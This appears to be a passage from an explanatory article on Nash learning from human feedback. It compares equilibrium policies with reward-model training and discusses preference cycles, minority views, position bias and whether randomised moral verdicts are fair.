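Neither policy is better by every standard. Always giving A wins 65% of comparisons against an even mix of B and C, while the equilibrium wins only 50%. The equilibrium protects against its strongest rival, which matters if people will keep comparing the policy with alternatives, but it is less clear why someone asking for moral advice should care about that.

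The equilibrium does have a practical advantage when the data contain near-duplicates. Adding a paraphrase of C changed the Bradley–Terry ranking in the earlier example of a 70% cycle. Here, C and its paraphrase would split the same 4/7, and the chances of A and B wouldn't change. Munos and colleagues make the related point that a reward model's scores, unlike an ideal pairwise model's predictions, depend on which replies people compared.

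Nash learning can also stop a policy from circling among A, B and C as developers retrain it. Munos and colleagues train the policy against a blend of itself and its starting point, and prove that it settles at an equilibrium when the set of replies is finite. Their method, like ordinary training, penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. In the uneven cycle, if the policy starts out equally likely to give each reply and the penalty weight is 0.1, at equilibrium it would give A about 43% of the time, B about 15% and C about 42%.

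They tested the method by training models to summarise texts, with another language model as the judge. The best version won 60% of the time against a policy trained with a reward model, while simple self-play won 49%. The researchers say they weren't trying to show that Nash learning is superior, since the two approaches also relied on different preference models. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes another method that keeps cycles by treating the comparisons as a weighted network.

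### When does the policy mix its replies?

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied and there is no penalty for drifting, the policy at equilibrium always gives the same reply exactly when a majority prefers that reply to each of the others. Otherwise, it mixes at least three replies. The policy can therefore settle on one reply even when some of the others form a cycle. In one of their examples, three replies form a cycle but a fourth is preferred to each of them 51% to 53% of the time, so the policy always gives the fourth. The majorities in the health-rationing experiment would also lead it to choose group E every time.

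They see this as a way to preserve minority views. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people, each with one strong preference. If the groups make up 31%, 34.5% and 34.5% of the population, the policy gives the three replies 34.5%, 34.5% and 31% of the time, while a policy that maximises a single score always gives the same reply. A small change in group sizes can switch the single-score policy to a different reply but barely affects the other policy.

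But without a penalty, Nash learning preserves minority views only when no reply beats all the others. If a question has two possible answers and 51% of people prefer one, Nash learning gives that answer every time, just as a single score does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that aims for proportional representation instead.

Liu and colleagues also prove that an overall winner becomes unlikely as the number of replies grows. With three labelers, the probability falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. As with their result on cycles, this is partly because there are so few labelers.

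### Noise and position bias

A more flexible model can also learn patterns that aren't preferences. For 30 options, a single-score model estimates 29 differences, while a full table of pairs has 435 strengths to estimate. If three options are equally good and each pair gets 21 random answers, the majorities will form a cycle a quarter of the time. A model that can represent cycles may learn this one as if it were a real preference.

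Small errors can also change the equilibrium abruptly. In the uneven example, if C beat A just 50.1% of the time, the equilibrium would give A about a third of the time and C about two thirds. If A beat C 50.1% of the time, A would beat both alternatives and the policy would always give A. Even with the original 60% preference for C, a sample of 20 answers would put A ahead about 13% of the time. A penalty for drifting makes the change more gradual.

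Antisymmetry removes position bias from the model's predictions, but not from its training labels. In the earlier example, position bias alone produced the 70% cycle among three equally good options. A Bradley–Terry model correctly gives those options equal scores, while the arrow model reproduces the cycle even though nobody has circular preferences.

Randomising the order of each pair largely fixes this. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning can still find the maximal lottery when indifferent people have to choose, provided they choose at random. The paper considers this assumption reasonable if developers randomise the order. A bias among people who do have a preference still distorts the result slightly. With b = 0.5 and a balanced order, each chance in the uneven example changes by less than one percentage point.

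### Should a moral verdict depend on chance?

A chatbot that followed the uneven equilibrium could tell one person to report a friend's crime and tell another, in the same situation, to keep quiet. Most people expect similar cases to be handled alike, and there would be no reason to give either person for the difference. This objection is stronger when a system decides who receives treatment than when it gives advice that people can ignore.

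Chance isn't always unfair, however. In the kidney experiment that allowed coin flips, people often chose to let a coin decide between two particular patients. Nash learning, by contrast, randomises whenever no option beats all the others, even if everyone who answered thinks that chance should play no part.

Developers could make the random choice once and apply it to all similar cases. That would treat people consistently, but it would defeat the purpose of using the equilibrium, because in every case most people would prefer one of the rejected verdicts. It would also remove the minority views that mixing was supposed to preserve.

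Average preferences can also hide serious objections. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that when two replies win equally often, Nash learning can't distinguish one that some people strongly prefer and others strongly reject from one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. They give bad outcomes more weight in the objective, and report that safety improved without a significant fall in how often people would prefer the policy's replies. This safety result is more relevant to moral judgment than a test on summaries.

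Even when a cycle is real and nobody has made a mistake, mixing may be the wrong response to it. Someone who always followed the limited-aggregation rule would give circular answers about the death, the lost legs and the headaches. A policy trained on those answers would choose each option a third of the time, so it would sometimes cure headaches and let a person die. But given all three options, someone following the rule would always save the legs. Developers can't learn this from pairwise comparisons and would have to ask people to choose from all three options at once.
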